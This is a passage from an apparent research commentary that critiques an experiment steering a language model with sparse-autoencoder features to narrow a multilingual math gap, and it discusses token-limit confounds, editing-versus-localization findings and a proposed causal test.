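Steering might also help without improving the model's reasoning. Song and colleagues stopped every answer after 1,024 tokens. Text in some languages takes more tokens than the same text in English, so part of the gap could come from unfinished solutions, and steering that shortens answers would close that part. They don't report how many answers reached the limit. When steered with Spanish features, Gemma also wrote about nine fewer of its 311 answers (3%) in Vietnamese and solved a net seven more problems. The change of language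 could account for that gain, though most other settings showed no such change.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful remedy can be misleading about where a model encodes a behavior. Earlier researchers had found 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness, and adding a simple direction there made answers more truthful. The same method worked much worse at random heads, which seemed to confirm that the 16 heads were the right location. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at random heads were often as effective as those at the chosen heads, and nearly as effective as fine-tuning the model. Five of 24 randomly picked single heads worked as well on their own, and none of the five had looked promising beforehand.

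So a model's behaviour can improve through many parts that are unrelated to its original fault. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly argues that a successful edit doesn't show whether editing that component was necessary. A trained edit is more flexible than adding a fixed set of SAE directions, so the result doesn't apply directly to Song and colleagues' experiment. But random SAE directions did close nearly half the gap in Vietnamese.

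To test whether these features cause the gap, an experimenter could set each one in a Korean solution to its level in the English solution to the same problem, then do the reverse for the English solution. If low activity in these features causes the gap, the first change should raise Korean accuracy and the second should lower English accuracy by a similar amount. Song and colleagues' ablation doesn't replace the second change, because it could push the features well below their Korean levels. Such a large change might lower English accuracy even if the normal Korean levels were high enough to solve the problems.
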